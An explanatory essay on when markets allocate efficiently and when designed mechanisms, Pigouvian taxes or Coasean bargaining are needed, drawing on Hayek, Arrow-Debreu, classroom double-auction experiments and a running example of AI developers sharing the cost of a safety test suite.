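# When markets allocate well and when a designed mechanism is needed: externalities, public goods, concentrated power and shared AI safety goods

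## What do market and centralised allocation mean, and how are they judged?

In economics, an allocation is a division of goods, money or anything else of value among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) repeats the economic historian Karl Polanyi's classification of the ways societies arrive at allocations: people return favours, produce for their own use, trade, or hand goods over to a central authority that distributes them. In a market, buyers and sellers exchange goods and services out of self-interest, usually for money, and prices form as they trade. In centralised allocation, one body, such as a ministry, a regulator or the management of a firm, decides who gets what.

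Two branches of economics bear on the choice between market and centralised allocation. Welfare economics is the study of how good an allocation is for the people it affects, and of when trade alone leads to a good one. Mechanism design is the study of what rules can achieve when the people subject to them know things that the rule-maker does not. Leonid Hurwicz began this field in 1960 and shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

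In a simple example, three companies develop similar AI systems and could all use the same suite of safety tests. The suite is a set of tasks and scoring programs that test, for instance, whether a model will help a user break into a computer network. It would cost more than any one company would gain from it, but less than the three would gain together. Somebody has to decide whether to build it and who pays.

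### Four arrangements

Under free trade, the decision is left to whoever wants to make a deal. One developer might build the suite and sell licences to the other two, an outside testing firm might build it and sell licences to all three, or the three developers might sign a contract to split the cost. If nobody makes a deal, the suite doesn't get built.

Corrected trade leaves decisions with the same people but changes what their choices cost them. A government could tax every release of an untested model, cap the number of such releases, or adopt a liability rule under which a developer pays for the damage its model causes. Each of these gives developers more reason to buy a test suite that catches faults. Kellogg Insight's *Nobel Designs* mentions the case of carbon emissions, where a government can tax emissions or cap the total and let firms trade permits. Either way, each firm still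 decides how much to emit.

A designed mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or bids into an allocation and payments. For example, an agency could publish a rule and then ask each of the three developers to report what the suite is worth to it. If the reported values add up to at least the cost, the agency builds the suite and charges each developer by a stated formula. A centrally cleared auction has the same structure, since bidders submit bids and the auctioneer applies a known rule to decide who gets what and at what price. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) gives Hurwicz's definition, in which participants send messages to one another or to a "message center", and a rule that everyone knows beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages.

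Direct command needs no messages. The agency orders the suite, picks the builder and sends out the bills.

Mechanism and command are both centralised, because in each a single body issues the decision, but they use different sources of information. An agency that commands relies on what it already knows or can find out by inspection. It may consult the developers, but it can discount their answers. An agency that runs a mechanism doesn't need its own estimate of what the suite is worth to anyone. It takes the values from the developers' reports and applies a rule it has already fixed, which leaves it no discretion. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the developers have reason to report truthfully. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible if each participant does best by telling the truth.

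These categories overlap. Hurwicz's definition covers ordinary markets, where the messages are offers to buy and sell, so the Academy uses "allocation mechanisms" for markets, regulation and management orders. In the narrower sense, a mechanism is a set of rules that somebody designed for a purpose, which includes an auction but not a street market.

Some real arrangements also fit poorly on a scale from market to state. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, described Californian water companies, city utilities and residents who shared an overdrawn groundwater basin. They addressed the problem through a private association, the courts and the legislature, an approach that resembled neither a textbook market nor a hierarchy. Three AI developers could likewise set up their own testing body. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was more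 critical of such intermediate arrangements. He equated letting an organised industry do its own planning with monopoly.

### Pareto efficiency and total surplus

Economists mostly use two standards to judge whether one arrangement is better than another. An allocation is Pareto efficient when no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Total surplus is the sum of everyone's gains in money terms, counting harms to outsiders as losses.

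The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a popular account of mechanism design, has an example that illustrates both; the dollar figures are added here. Erika owns a piano that is worth $300 to her, meaning that she would sell it for any price above $300 but not for less. It is worth $500 to Peter. As long as Erika keeps the piano, the allocation is not Pareto efficient, because a sale at $420 would leave her $120 better off and him $80 better off. After the sale, the allocation is efficient, because Erika would have to pay Peter at least $500 to get the piano back without making him worse off, and it is worth only $300 to her.

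The sale adds $120 + $80 = $200 to total surplus. At a price of $310, Erika would gain $10 and Peter $190, which again makes $200. If the piano is worth *x* to the seller and *y* to the buyer, and the price is *p*, the seller gains *p* − *x* and the buyer gains *y* − *p*. The total is *y* − *x* at any price, so the price affects only how the two divide the gain.

If a neighbour downstairs would pay $50 to avoid hearing Peter practise, the sale still raises total surplus, by $150. But it is no longer a Pareto improvement (a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody), because the neighbour loses. It would become one again if Peter paid her $50. A change raises total surplus whenever the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Economists accept this because almost every real policy hurts someone, and the Pareto criterion cannot rank a policy that helps some people and hurts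 others against the status quo.

Neither measure takes rights into account. Suppose Peter takes the piano without paying. He gains $500 and Erika loses $300, so total surplus rises by $200, just as in an honest sale, and the new allocation is also Pareto efficient. Both measures also take the initial distribution of wealth as given. Peter's $500 is what he is willing to pay, which depends partly on what he owns. For a far better pianist who had only $100, the piano would be counted as worth at most $100.

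Pareto efficiency doesn't measure fairness either. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of a free online textbook, points out that a very unequal distribution of food is Pareto efficient if all the food is eaten by someone who enjoys it even a little, while others starve. In another chapter, *The rules of the game*, a woman finds a $100 bill in the street and offers her friend one cent. Most people would call that unfair, though they might change their minds if they learned that she had just lost her job and her home. An even split would seem fair, unless they learned that the friend had threatened her. People judge both the shares and how they came about, and efficiency measures neither. Following the economist Amartya Sen, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between defences of markets based on prior rights, such as a right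 to dispose of one's property, and defences based on results. The piano calculation is relevant only to defences based on results.

### Prices, outsiders and kinds of goods

A price taker is a buyer or seller too small to move the price by its own choice, such as a supermarket shopper or a wheat farmer who sells into a world market. Market power is the ability of one buyer or seller to move the price, or the terms of a deal, to its own advantage, as the only employer in a region can do with wages. Price takers matter because competitive trade among them leads to a Pareto efficient allocation under further conditions, which never hold strictly in practice.

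The neighbour who hears the piano illustrates another of those conditions. If the noise costs her $250 instead of $50, the sale lowers total surplus by $50, but Erika and Peter still trade because neither of them pays for the noise. An externality is a cost or benefit that a choice has for others and that prices don't reflect. Someone who gets a flu vaccination, for example, also protects the other passengers on the bus, who pay nothing for that benefit.

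Goods differ in two respects. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich. It is excludable if its owner can shut out people who do not pay, as a cinema can. Paul Samuelson distinguished only two types in 1954, private and public. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965, and Elinor and Vincent Ostrom added common-pool resources in 1977. Most of the examples in the table come from Elinor Ostrom, who preferred the name "toll goods" for club goods.

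| | Rival: use leaves less for others | Non-rival: use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable: the owner can easily shut people out** | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Club goods: theatres, private clubs |
| **Non-excludable: shutting people out is hard or impossible** | Common-pool resources: fisheries, groundwater, forests | Public goods: national defence, weather forecasts, knowledge |

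The Nobel Prize account calls any non-rival good a public good, including television programmes, whereas the table uses the term only for goods that are also non-excludable. The difference affects who will pay, because a broadcaster can scramble its signal and charge viewers for access, but a country cannot charge residents individually for protection from invasion.

Both properties come in degrees and can change over time. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) stresses that they depend on technology and institutions, so a new way to keep non-payers out can turn a public good into something that firms sell. Three developers can run the same test suite without using it up, so the suite is a club good if its builder keeps it on its own servers and charges for access. Once the builder publishes the files, nobody can keep others from using them, and the suite becomes a public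 good.

### When everyone's best choice leaves everyone worse off

Nash equilibrium is a concept for predicting what participants will choose. It is a set of choices, one for each participant, such that nobody could do better by changing only their own. For example, drivers are in a Nash equilibrium when they all keep to the right, because a driver who switched sides alone would crash.

A game in CORE Econ shows that an equilibrium can be inefficient. Two farmers, Anil and Bala, each choose between a pesticide that harms the other's crop and a gentler method of pest control. Each pair of numbers gives Anil's payoff first, then Bala's.

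| | Bala: gentle method | Bala: pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| **Anil: gentle method** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anil: pesticide** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Bala uses the gentle method, Anil gets 3 from doing the same and 4 from using the pesticide. If Bala uses the pesticide, Anil gets 1 from the gentle method and 2 from the pesticide. Anil therefore does better with the pesticide whatever Bala does. Bala faces the same payoffs, so both spray and each gets 2. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient, because both would prefer to get 3 each. An efficient allocation need not be better for everyone than an inefficient one. When only one farmer sprays, the outcome is efficient because any change would hurt that farmer, who gets 4, but it is not a Pareto improvement on both spraying because the other farmer gets 1 instead of 2.

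Self-interest can also lead to a good outcome. In another of the textbook's games, the same two farmers choose between growing rice and cassava. In equilibrium, each grows the crop that suits his land, which is the best outcome for both. Whether to leave people to their own choices depends on which kind of game they are in.

### The all-knowing planner

To measure such losses, economists imagine a planner who knows what everything costs and how much everyone values it, and who picks the allocation with the largest total surplus. (The planner may weigh some people's gains more heavily than others', which leads to a different choice among the efficient allocations.) This planner gives Peter the piano if the neighbour minds little and leaves it with Erika if the neighbour minds a lot. The planner has both farmers use the gentle method, for a total payoff of 6. By themselves they reach only 4,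 so they lose 2 at the equilibrium.

No such planner exists, and Hayek gave the classic account of why none could. The relevant information is scattered among millions of people. If one mind had all of it, he wrote, "the problem which remains is purely one of logic". Much of the information concerns passing circumstances, such as a ship about to sail half empty or a machine standing idle this week. Statistics leave it out because their compilers have to group unlike things together. Prices solve part of the problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world economise on it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

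Hayek accepted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. For the test suite, such a panel may well know best how to probe a model for dangerous skills, but it would still not know which developer has engineers to spare this month, or how much an early warning would save each company. Hayek's tin example is also limited, because it relies on tin having a price. The noise through Peter's floor has no price, so information about the neighbour's loss doesn't reach anyone who could act on it.

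The second obstacle is that people may not want to tell the centre everything they know, even if doing so took no effort. Erika gains by overstating what the piano is worth to her, and Peter gains by understating what it is worth to him. A developer whose bill depends on its answer has the same reason as Peter to understate the value of the suite. Hayek's dispute with Oskar Lange and other economists who defended socialist planning helped to turn attention to this exchange of information. According to the Nobel Prize's *Optimizing Social Institutions*, the dispute led to the idea of economic institutions as systems of communication and contributed to Hurwicz's later work.

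The planner is therefore a useful standard for judging markets but not a workable proposal. If a market falls short of the planner's total, a ministry would not necessarily come closer, because it also lacks the planner's information and hears from the same interested parties. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a lower standard that mechanism designers often use, which is the best result any set of rules could achieve when people reveal what they know only if it suits them. By that standard, some markets that are not fully efficient still do as well as any alternative.

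## When do markets allocate well on their own?

The first welfare theorem gives conditions under which people who trade for their own benefit reach a Pareto efficient allocation without a planner. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu independently proved its modern form in 1951. In *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, Geanakoplos calls their four-line proof the most important argument in neoclassical economics.

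The theorem concerns competitive equilibrium. Debreu's *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum* (2013, a reissue of a 1954 paper) defines this as a state in which, at current prices, no consumer can do better without spending more, no producer can make a larger profit, and the amounts people want to buy match the amounts for sale.

Suppose that a thousand farmers each bring ten sacks of rice to market, and another thousand each bring ten sacks of cassava. Each farmer wants both foods, and his satisfaction is the square root of the product of his sacks of rice and his sacks of cassava. If both crops sell for $1 a sack, everyone has $10 to spend and buys five sacks of each, which uses up the whole supply. A planner then tries to improve on this by giving one farmer six sacks of rice and five of cassava. That bundle costs $11, which is $1 more than his income. Since the total amount of food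 hasn't changed, the other farmers' bundles together cost $1 less than their combined incomes. At least one of them has a bundle that he could have bought with money left over, so he is worse off than with the one he chose.

The general proof works the same way. Let *p* be the list of equilibrium prices, *eᵢ* the goods person *i* starts with, and *xᵢ* the bundle *i* buys. The bundle's cost, *p·xᵢ*, is price times quantity summed over all goods. Suppose some other allocation, with bundles *yᵢ*, makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

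1. If person *i* is better off with *yᵢ*, then *p·yᵢ* > *p·eᵢ*, because otherwise *i* would have bought it. This line needs **a market for every good** that *i* cares about, so that *i* could have ordered *yᵢ* at a price. It also needs **price taking**: *i* picks the best affordable bundle and doesn't hold back in order to move the price.
2. If person *i* is exactly as well off with *yᵢ*, then *p·yᵢ* ≥ *p·eᵢ*. If *yᵢ* cost less, *i* could have spent the change on something extra and ended up better off than with *xᵢ*. This line needs **preferences that always want more** of something.
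3. Adding up everyone's budgets gives *p·Σyᵢ* > *p·Σeᵢ*. The sum makes sense because everyone faces the same prices and the total is finite.
4. But the new allocation can hand out no more than people brought to market, so its total value cannot be higher. The supposed improvement is therefore impossible.

In an economy with firms, each firm has already chosen the production plan that earns the most profit at the equilibrium prices, so no other plan can raise the total value of the available goods at those prices.

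The pesticide game from the previous section shows what happens when some goods have no market. Anil would prefer an allocation in which he buys the same things and Bala doesn't spray. It would cost him nothing extra, so line 1 fails. Geanakoplos recounts that Arrow proposed in 1969 to treat such losses as the result of missing markets. If Anil could buy a spray-free season from Bala, it would be part of his bundle like any other good. Line 1 also fails for a farmer who grows all the rice in the region. He might prefer the bundle he could afford by selling two more sacks at today's price, but he doesn't sell them because that would lower the price of all his rice.

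Older proofs relied on calculus and assumed that everyone consumes some of every good. Arrow realised during a talk about housing that most people live in just one kind of house and consume nothing of most other goods too. The proof by budgets doesn't need that assumption.

The theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists, but Arrow and Debreu proved in 1954 that one does under very general conditions, for instance if everyone starts with some of every good and preferences and technology have the right shape. Trade may still not lead to it. The nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras supposed that prices would rise where demand exceeded supply and fall where supply exceeded demand, until all markets balanced. Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz could prove this only for several kinds of economies.

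### Reaching a chosen allocation

By the second welfare theorem, which needs stronger assumptions, any Pareto efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium for some distribution of initial holdings. If a government wants each Bala to have seven sacks of each food and each Anil three, it can move four sacks of rice from each Anil to each Bala before the market opens, then let them trade. At $1 a sack, each Anil then has $6 to spend and each Bala $14, and they buy the amounts the government wanted.

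The transfer is difficult in practice. It must not depend on anything the farmers can change, because if the government took 40% of whatever rice Anil grew, he might grow less. To set such transfers, a government would need to know what everyone is able to earn, and people have reason to hide that. The historian of economics Mark Blaug called the theorem a "fairy tale" for this reason.

It also needs convexity. For consumers, this means that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. For firms, it rules out economies of scale. Suppose a product costs $100 to develop and $1 per copy after that, and fifty people would each pay up to $10 for a copy. Making fifty copies is efficient, since they cost $150 and are worth $500 to the buyers. But no price leads a price-taking firm to make exactly fifty. At $1 or less, it would lose money on any output, so it makes no copies.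 At any price above $1, it would want to sell without limit, because each extra copy adds to its profit. The suite of AI safety tests from the previous section has the same cost structure, because writing the tasks costs a lot and giving another developer access costs little.

The first welfare theorem doesn't require convexity, so any competitive equilibrium is efficient whatever the technology. With large economies of scale, however, one may not exist.

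### How many traders it takes

Price taking is an assumption about behaviour that economists have tried to derive from the number of traders. One approach is to leave out prices and study the core, the set of allocations that no group can improve on for all its members by leaving with what they own and trading among themselves.

With one Anil and one Bala, every even mix is in the core, whether Anil ends up with one sack of each food or nine. Now suppose there are two Anils and two Balas, and each Anil is to get three sacks of each food while each Bala gets seven. The two Anils can instead trade with just one Bala. Together the three own twenty sacks of rice and ten of cassava. They can give that Bala ten sacks of rice and five of cassava, which raises his satisfaction from 7 to √50, or about 7.07. Each Anil then gets five sacks of rice and two and a half of cassava, which raises his satisfaction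 from 3 to about 3.54. The second Bala is left without a partner.

| Farmers of each type | Sacks of each food that an Anil can get in the core |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 10 |
| 2 | 4.14 to 5.86 |
| 10 | 4.87 to 5.13 |
| 100 | 4.99 to 5.01 |

Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that, in general, as an economy grows by adding copies of the same types of people, the core shrinks until only competitive equilibria remain. Competition for partners leads to the market outcome even though the argument doesn't assume a market price. It does assume that the members of any group can find each other and sign a contract at no cost, and that everyone knows what everyone else has and wants.

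John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite dropped the last of these assumptions in 1976. In their model, traders report their demands and the reports determine the price, so a trader can gain by reporting falsely. They showed that this gain normally becomes negligible in a large economy. The exception is an economy where a tiny change in demand can make the equilibrium price jump.

How large a market has to be depends on how quickly the temptation to misstate one's value fades as traders are added. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The rate of convergence to efficiency in the buyer's bid double auction*, studied one type of double auction, in which buyers submit bids, sellers submit asking prices, and a fixed rule turns them into a single price. They showed that with *m* traders on each side, the gap between a trader's bid and true value is at most of order 1/*m*, so ten times as many traders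 cut the bound on the gap to a tenth.

Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, showed that the share of surplus lost falls even faster, in proportion to 1/*m*². A rough count explains the square. If everyone shades their bid by about *c*/*m*, only trades with a gain smaller than that are at risk. About *c* of the *m* possible trades have such a small gain, however large the market is. Each is worth at most about *c*/*m*, so the total loss is around *c*²/*m*. The total gain from trade grows in proportion to *m*, so the share lost is proportional to 1/*m*².

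Other pricing rules lose more than the double auction. With *m* traders on each side, a working-paper version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* gives a loss of order 1/*m* for a rule with separate prices for buyers and sellers, and 1/√*m* for a price fixed in advance. Ignoring constants, a market with a hundred traders on each side would lose one part in 10,000 under the double auction, one in a hundred under the dual price and one in ten under the fixed price. A fixed price gives traders no reason to lie, but it can't adjust when there are more buyers than sellers. The double auction allows some lying because its price adjusts to what traders reveal.

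These results are about rates, and they give little assurance that a market will allocate well when *m* is one or two. A single buyer and a single seller who each know only their own value will sometimes fail to agree on a worthwhile trade, and a few large producers can gain by restricting output.

### Trading in the classroom

In experiments published in 1962, the economist Vernon Smith tested whether students trading with each other would reach the competitive equilibrium price. He gave each buyer a card with the most they could pay and each seller a card with the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. The students then called out bids and offers until trading stopped, and repeated this for several rounds. In the first test, eleven buyers faced eleven sellers and the equilibrium price was $2.00. From the third round on, average prices were within a few cents of it.

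Far more data of this kind now comes from MobLab, an online platform for classroom experiments. It runs a standard double auction for economics courses, and its records for ten countries and regions cover 9,023 trading periods. In the most common version, five buyers and five sellers can each trade up to three units, and the predicted equilibrium is thirteen trades at a price between 110 and 114. On average, students realised 81.5% of the available surplus. The median was higher because a few very poor sessions pulled down the average. Prices started 15.3% above the equilibrium and ended only 1.7% above it.

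An average efficiency of 81.5% is high for ten people who don't know each other's values, but it leaves nearly a fifth of the gains unrealised. Slightly less than half of the loss came from trades by people who would not have traded in equilibrium, and the rest from worthwhile trades that never took place. Most classes played only one or two periods and few instructors paid students for good results, which probably lowered the average. A model fitted to the data predicts efficiency of about 92% after 25 periods. Classroom markets don't always do this well. In a separate set of 243, average prices were close to equilibrium about 70% of the time, and students traded too much about 60% of the time.

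Some of the market's success comes from the auction's rules rather than from the traders. In the MobLab data, successive price changes had a correlation of −0.46, meaning that a rise tended to be followed by a fall. Simulated traders who bid at random, but never at a loss, would produce about −0.5, while theories of more sophisticated bidding predict zero or a positive figure. Those theories fit better in the smaller markets, where a single trader has more influence on the price.

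In all these experiments, the goods are private and the experimenter fixes their value to each person in advance. The results are good evidence that markets can allocate well without large numbers of traders, at least when everyone sees the same bids and offers. They don't show what happens when the other conditions of the welfare theorem fail.

### When insurance is missing

"A market for every good" is a much stronger condition than it sounds. In 1953 Arrow extended the definition of a good to include the circumstances of its delivery. In Geanakoplos's example, an apple in New York when it snows in Paris is a different good from the same apple when it doesn't. With this definition, the welfare theorem also covers risk, but only if people can buy insurance against every possible event. They can't, because insurers refuse to cover many risks when they cannot observe how careful their customers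 are, and nobody writes contracts for events that nobody has thought of.

When some of these markets are missing, equilibrium is generally not Pareto efficient. That alone does not justify intervention, because a government might face the same obstacles as insurers. A fairer standard is constrained efficiency, which holds when a government that knows no more than private traders could not make everyone better off. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that such a government almost always could. In the same year, Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved a similar result for financial markets, where people could typically all gain by trading existing securities in different amounts.

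Drink-driving shows how this is possible. Suppose a thousand identical drivers share an insurance pool, and each extra drink adds $2 to the expected cost of accidents. The insurer can't see who drinks, so it spreads the cost over all premiums, and the drinker pays only a fifth of a cent of it. If the government taxes each drink by 50 cents and returns the money equally to everyone, people give up drinks that were worth at most about 50 cents more to them than they cost to make, and each drink given up saves the pool $2. Everyone gains, even though the government knows no more than the insurer about who drinks and drives, because the government can tax every drink sold and an insurer can't.

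A narrower version of the original theorem still holds. After competitive trade in the goods that have markets, no further deals at the going prices would help anyone. In special cases, such as an economy with only one consumer good, the outcome may also be constrained efficient. But Greenwald and Stiglitz's result does not show that actual governments improve matters. To choose the right alcohol tax, a government has to know how drinking responds to price and how accidents respond to drinking, and it has to want to use that knowledge well.

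### Prices as messages

The debate about socialism that led to Hayek's case for prices began when Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership of factories there would be no market for machines, and so no prices with which to compare production plans. Lange replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) describes his procedure, in which the board announces prices, production units respond to them, and the board revises the prices when shortages or surpluses appear.

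The first welfare theorem gives Lange some support, because its proof does not depend on who announces the prices. If managers choose the most profitable output at the board's prices and all markets balance, the allocation is efficient. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, describe Hayek's 1945 essay as primarily a response to Lange and to Abba Lerner, who held similar views. Hayek's point about passing circumstances applies to Lange's board too, because the half-empty ship will have sailed before the board revises its price for freight. Lange's procedure also closely resembles the price adjustment that Walras imagined, so it offers no better guarantee of reaching equilibrium.

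Hurwicz made Hayek's claim precise by counting the numbers that people have to communicate. With *n* people and *g* goods, *g* − 1 prices are enough, because only relative prices matter. The trades of *n* − 1 people take *g* − 1 numbers each, because the budget determines the last number, and the remaining person's trade must balance the others. That makes *n*(*g* − 1) numbers in total. Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter proved in 1974 that no procedure can reach efficient allocations across all such economies with fewer numbers. In 1982 James Jordan showed that competitive prices are essentially the only way to reach them with so few numbers while ensuring that nobody loses by taking part.

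For a thousand people and a hundred goods, the count is 99,000. Describing their tastes to a planner instead would take 5,150 coefficients per person, or over five million in total, even with a simple quadratic formula. But the 99,000 figure covers only confirming that a proposed set of prices and trades is an equilibrium, and finding one may take many more messages. The count also applies only if people respond honestly and the conditions for an equilibrium hold, including convexity.

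Goods that people want in bundles often violate that last condition. Suppose a government sells two radio licences. One company would pay $100 for both but nothing for either alone, while another would pay $60 for either but has no use for a second. Selling both to the first company is efficient. But the second company will buy a licence unless each costs at least $60, and at those prices the pair costs at least $120, so the first company won't buy it. The seller needs to price the bundle separately, for example by charging $90 for both licences and $65 for one.

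Prices can lose their advantage when there are many items to allocate. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal showed in 2006 that any procedure that guarantees an efficient allocation must also reveal prices that support it, and that in the worst case these include a price for every possible bundle. Twenty items can form more than a million bundles, and thirty can form more than a billion. The result applies to every procedure, so a planner does no better. With this many items, neither markets nor designed auctions can guarantee an efficient allocation in practice unless people's preferences are simpler than the worst case.

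### Does AI weaken Hayek's argument?

Acemoglu (2023) suggested that even if Hayek was right about decentralisation, AI may have changed the debate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig developed this idea in a model of a company with a head office and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. Everyone can put effort into improving the business, and people put in more effort if they own the assets that make it productive. If a manager can't pass on her knowledge of the neighbourhood, the company does best when she also owns the café, which is Hayek's conclusion restated as a theory of ownership.

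AI can change the result by turning local knowledge into data that the head office can own and by letting the head office process more data at once. With two managers, central ownership is then certain to be better if *λ* > 1 + 3*α*, where *λ* is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort and *α* is the share of the unmultiplied value that she could achieve alone. If *α* is 0.2, this condition requires coordination to raise the value by more than 60%. For *N* managers and a head office that can handle only *K* cafés, the condition becomes *λ* > (*N*/*K*)(1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). With ten cafés and *α* still at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.49 if the office can handle five and 1.24 if it can handle all ten.

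As evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to Walmart, which connected its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and let central managers decide what each shop would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of this happened long before modern AI, so it is evidence of what cheaper data processing can do, not of AI's effects. They also list forces that work against centralization, including rare situations with little data, unusual tastes and decisions that people want a human to make.

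Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the knowledge could just as well flow outwards, from headquarters to local owners. A franchise's manual already specifies many local decisions, while headquarters holds much of the know-how about marketing and supply chains. If AI gave a café owner that know-how, she might not need the franchise. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a company supports conclusions about command economies. This second doubt is particularly important because Walmart decides what to stock using prices from outside markets. Its success is evidence that firms can grow larger, but we can conclude little from it about an economy without such prices.

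Others hold that Hayek's argument survives. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, such as logistics, but not that it replaces markets. The AI company Thinking Machines has cited Hayek against centralised intelligence. Its statement appeared in a Wall Street Journal report, which DBx (2026) quotes on a blog named after Hayek. Experiments haven't settled the matter. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares planning methods in simulation, but its test does not yet require them to discover dispersed knowledge, the problem Hayek had in mind.

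More computing power weakens the claim that no central body could handle the data, but it has less effect on people's reasons to withhold or falsify it. Walmart can track its own sales, but a supplier that would be paid less if it revealed its true costs still has a reason to hide them, however good Walmart's software is.

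## What goes wrong when a choice affects outsiders, and can prices repair it?

Suppose many small firms make dye beside a river, at a cost of $20 a barrel. The most anyone would pay for the *q*-th barrel of the year is 100 − *q* dollars, so the tenth barrel is worth $90 to its buyer and the eightieth is worth $20. The waste from each barrel costs a fishery downstream $20 in lost fish. Dye makers and buyers are price takers, but there is no market for clean water.

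Competition drives the price down to $20, and at that price people buy 80 barrels. The last of these is worth $20 to its buyer but costs $40, counting the fish. The all-knowing planner would stop at 60 barrels, where the value of the last barrel equals its full cost (100 − *q* = 40). Over the 20 extra barrels, the loss per barrel rises steadily from zero to $20, averaging $10, so the market loses $200 of total surplus.

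The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou proposed the standard remedy in the early twentieth century. A Pigouvian tax charges producers, on each unit they make, an amount equal to the harm that one more unit does to others. Here the tax is $20 a barrel, which raises the price to $40 and cuts sales to 60.

| | No tax | Tax of $20 a barrel |
|---|---|---|
| Barrels sold | 80 | 60 |
| Buyers' gain | $3,200 | $1,800 |
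| Tax revenue | $0 | $1,200 |
| Fishery's loss | $1,600 | $1,200 |
| Total surplus | $1,600 | $1,800 |

The tax alone is not a Pareto improvement. Buyers lose $1,400, so they would still be $200 worse off even if they received all the revenue. The fishery, which gains $400, would have to pay them the remaining $200.

The tax also has to fall on the harm itself. Suppose a filter costing $5 per barrel of dye removes all the waste. A firm taxed $20 on the waste from each barrel will install the filter, but a firm taxed $20 on each barrel of dye won't, because the filter wouldn't lower its tax. A tax on profits would do even less, because a firm that keeps 70% of its profit makes the same choices as one that keeps all of it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proves this in a model of firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce one another's sales. In that model, each of *N* firms already bears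 1/*N* of the harm it causes, so the tax should cover only the rest. With ten firms and a total harm of $20 per unit, the tax would be $18 per unit.

### Bargaining over the river

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that taxing or restricting the polluter often leads to bad results. He described harm as reciprocal. Dye production may harm a fishery, but a rule that protects the fish harms the people who want dye. He argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

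To reduce the example to two parties, suppose the buyers own the dye works as a co-operative and make dye for their own use. The co-operative's net gain from the *q*-th barrel is then 80 − *q* dollars. Suppose also that the law is clear and bargaining costs nothing.

If the fishery has a right to clean water, the co-operative needs its permission for every barrel. The tenth barrel is worth $70 to the co-operative and costs the fishery $20, so both gain from a deal at any price in between. They can reach a deal on every barrel up to the sixtieth. After that, the co-operative would offer less than $20 and the fishery would refuse.

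If the co-operative has a right to pollute, it starts from 80 barrels. It gains almost nothing from the last barrel, and the fishery would pay up to $20 to prevent it. The two keep agreeing on cuts until they reach 60 barrels, where the co-operative would want $20 to give up another.

Both cases lead to 60 barrels because turning down a payment costs as much as paying a bill of the same size. In Coase's example, a rancher's third steer tramples $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, keeping it costs him the $3 the farmer would have paid him to get rid of it.

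The law still determines who ends up richer. The table shows the outcome if the two sides split the gains from their deal equally, measured against a year without dye.

| Who holds the right | Payment | Co-operative | Fishery | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | Co-operative pays $2,100 | +$900 | +$900 | $1,800 |
| Co-operative | Fishery pays $300 | +$3,300 | −$1,500 | $1,800 |

Economists call this result the Coase theorem. Medema (2020) divides it into two claims. The first is that if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, the outcome is efficient whoever starts with the rights. The second is that the outcome is also the same whoever starts with them, if wealth doesn't affect how people value what they bargain over. Suppose a factory gains $200 by polluting. A poor resident might be able to pay only $50 for clean air but refuse to sell her right to it for less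 than $500. The air then stays clean if she starts with the right and is polluted if the factory does, and both outcomes are efficient.

Bargaining can also lead to better outcomes than a tax. If the fishery could move upstream for $500, the best plan would be to move it and make 80 barrels, for a total surplus of $3,200 − $500 = $2,700. Two parties who bargain freely would agree to this. But if the government taxes dye by $20 a barrel and gives the revenue to the fishery as compensation, the fishery has no reason to move, and total surplus stays at $1,800.

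### When bargaining breaks down

Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption", because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When these steps are costly, who holds the right at the start also affects efficiency.

Suppose a deal costs $300 to arrange. If the fishery holds the right, the parties will pay this because a deal is worth $1,800 to them, leaving a total surplus of $1,500. If the co-operative holds the right, a deal would gain only $200, so the parties don't make one. Output stays at 80 barrels and total surplus at $1,600. It is therefore better here to give the co-operative the right to pollute, even though that leads to too much dye.

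Coase wanted economists to compare the actual costs of contracts, mergers, regulation and doing nothing. He believed that they overrated regulation, but he did not conclude that governments should leave harm to private contracts. He thought regulation was most likely to help when many people are affected, as with factory smoke.

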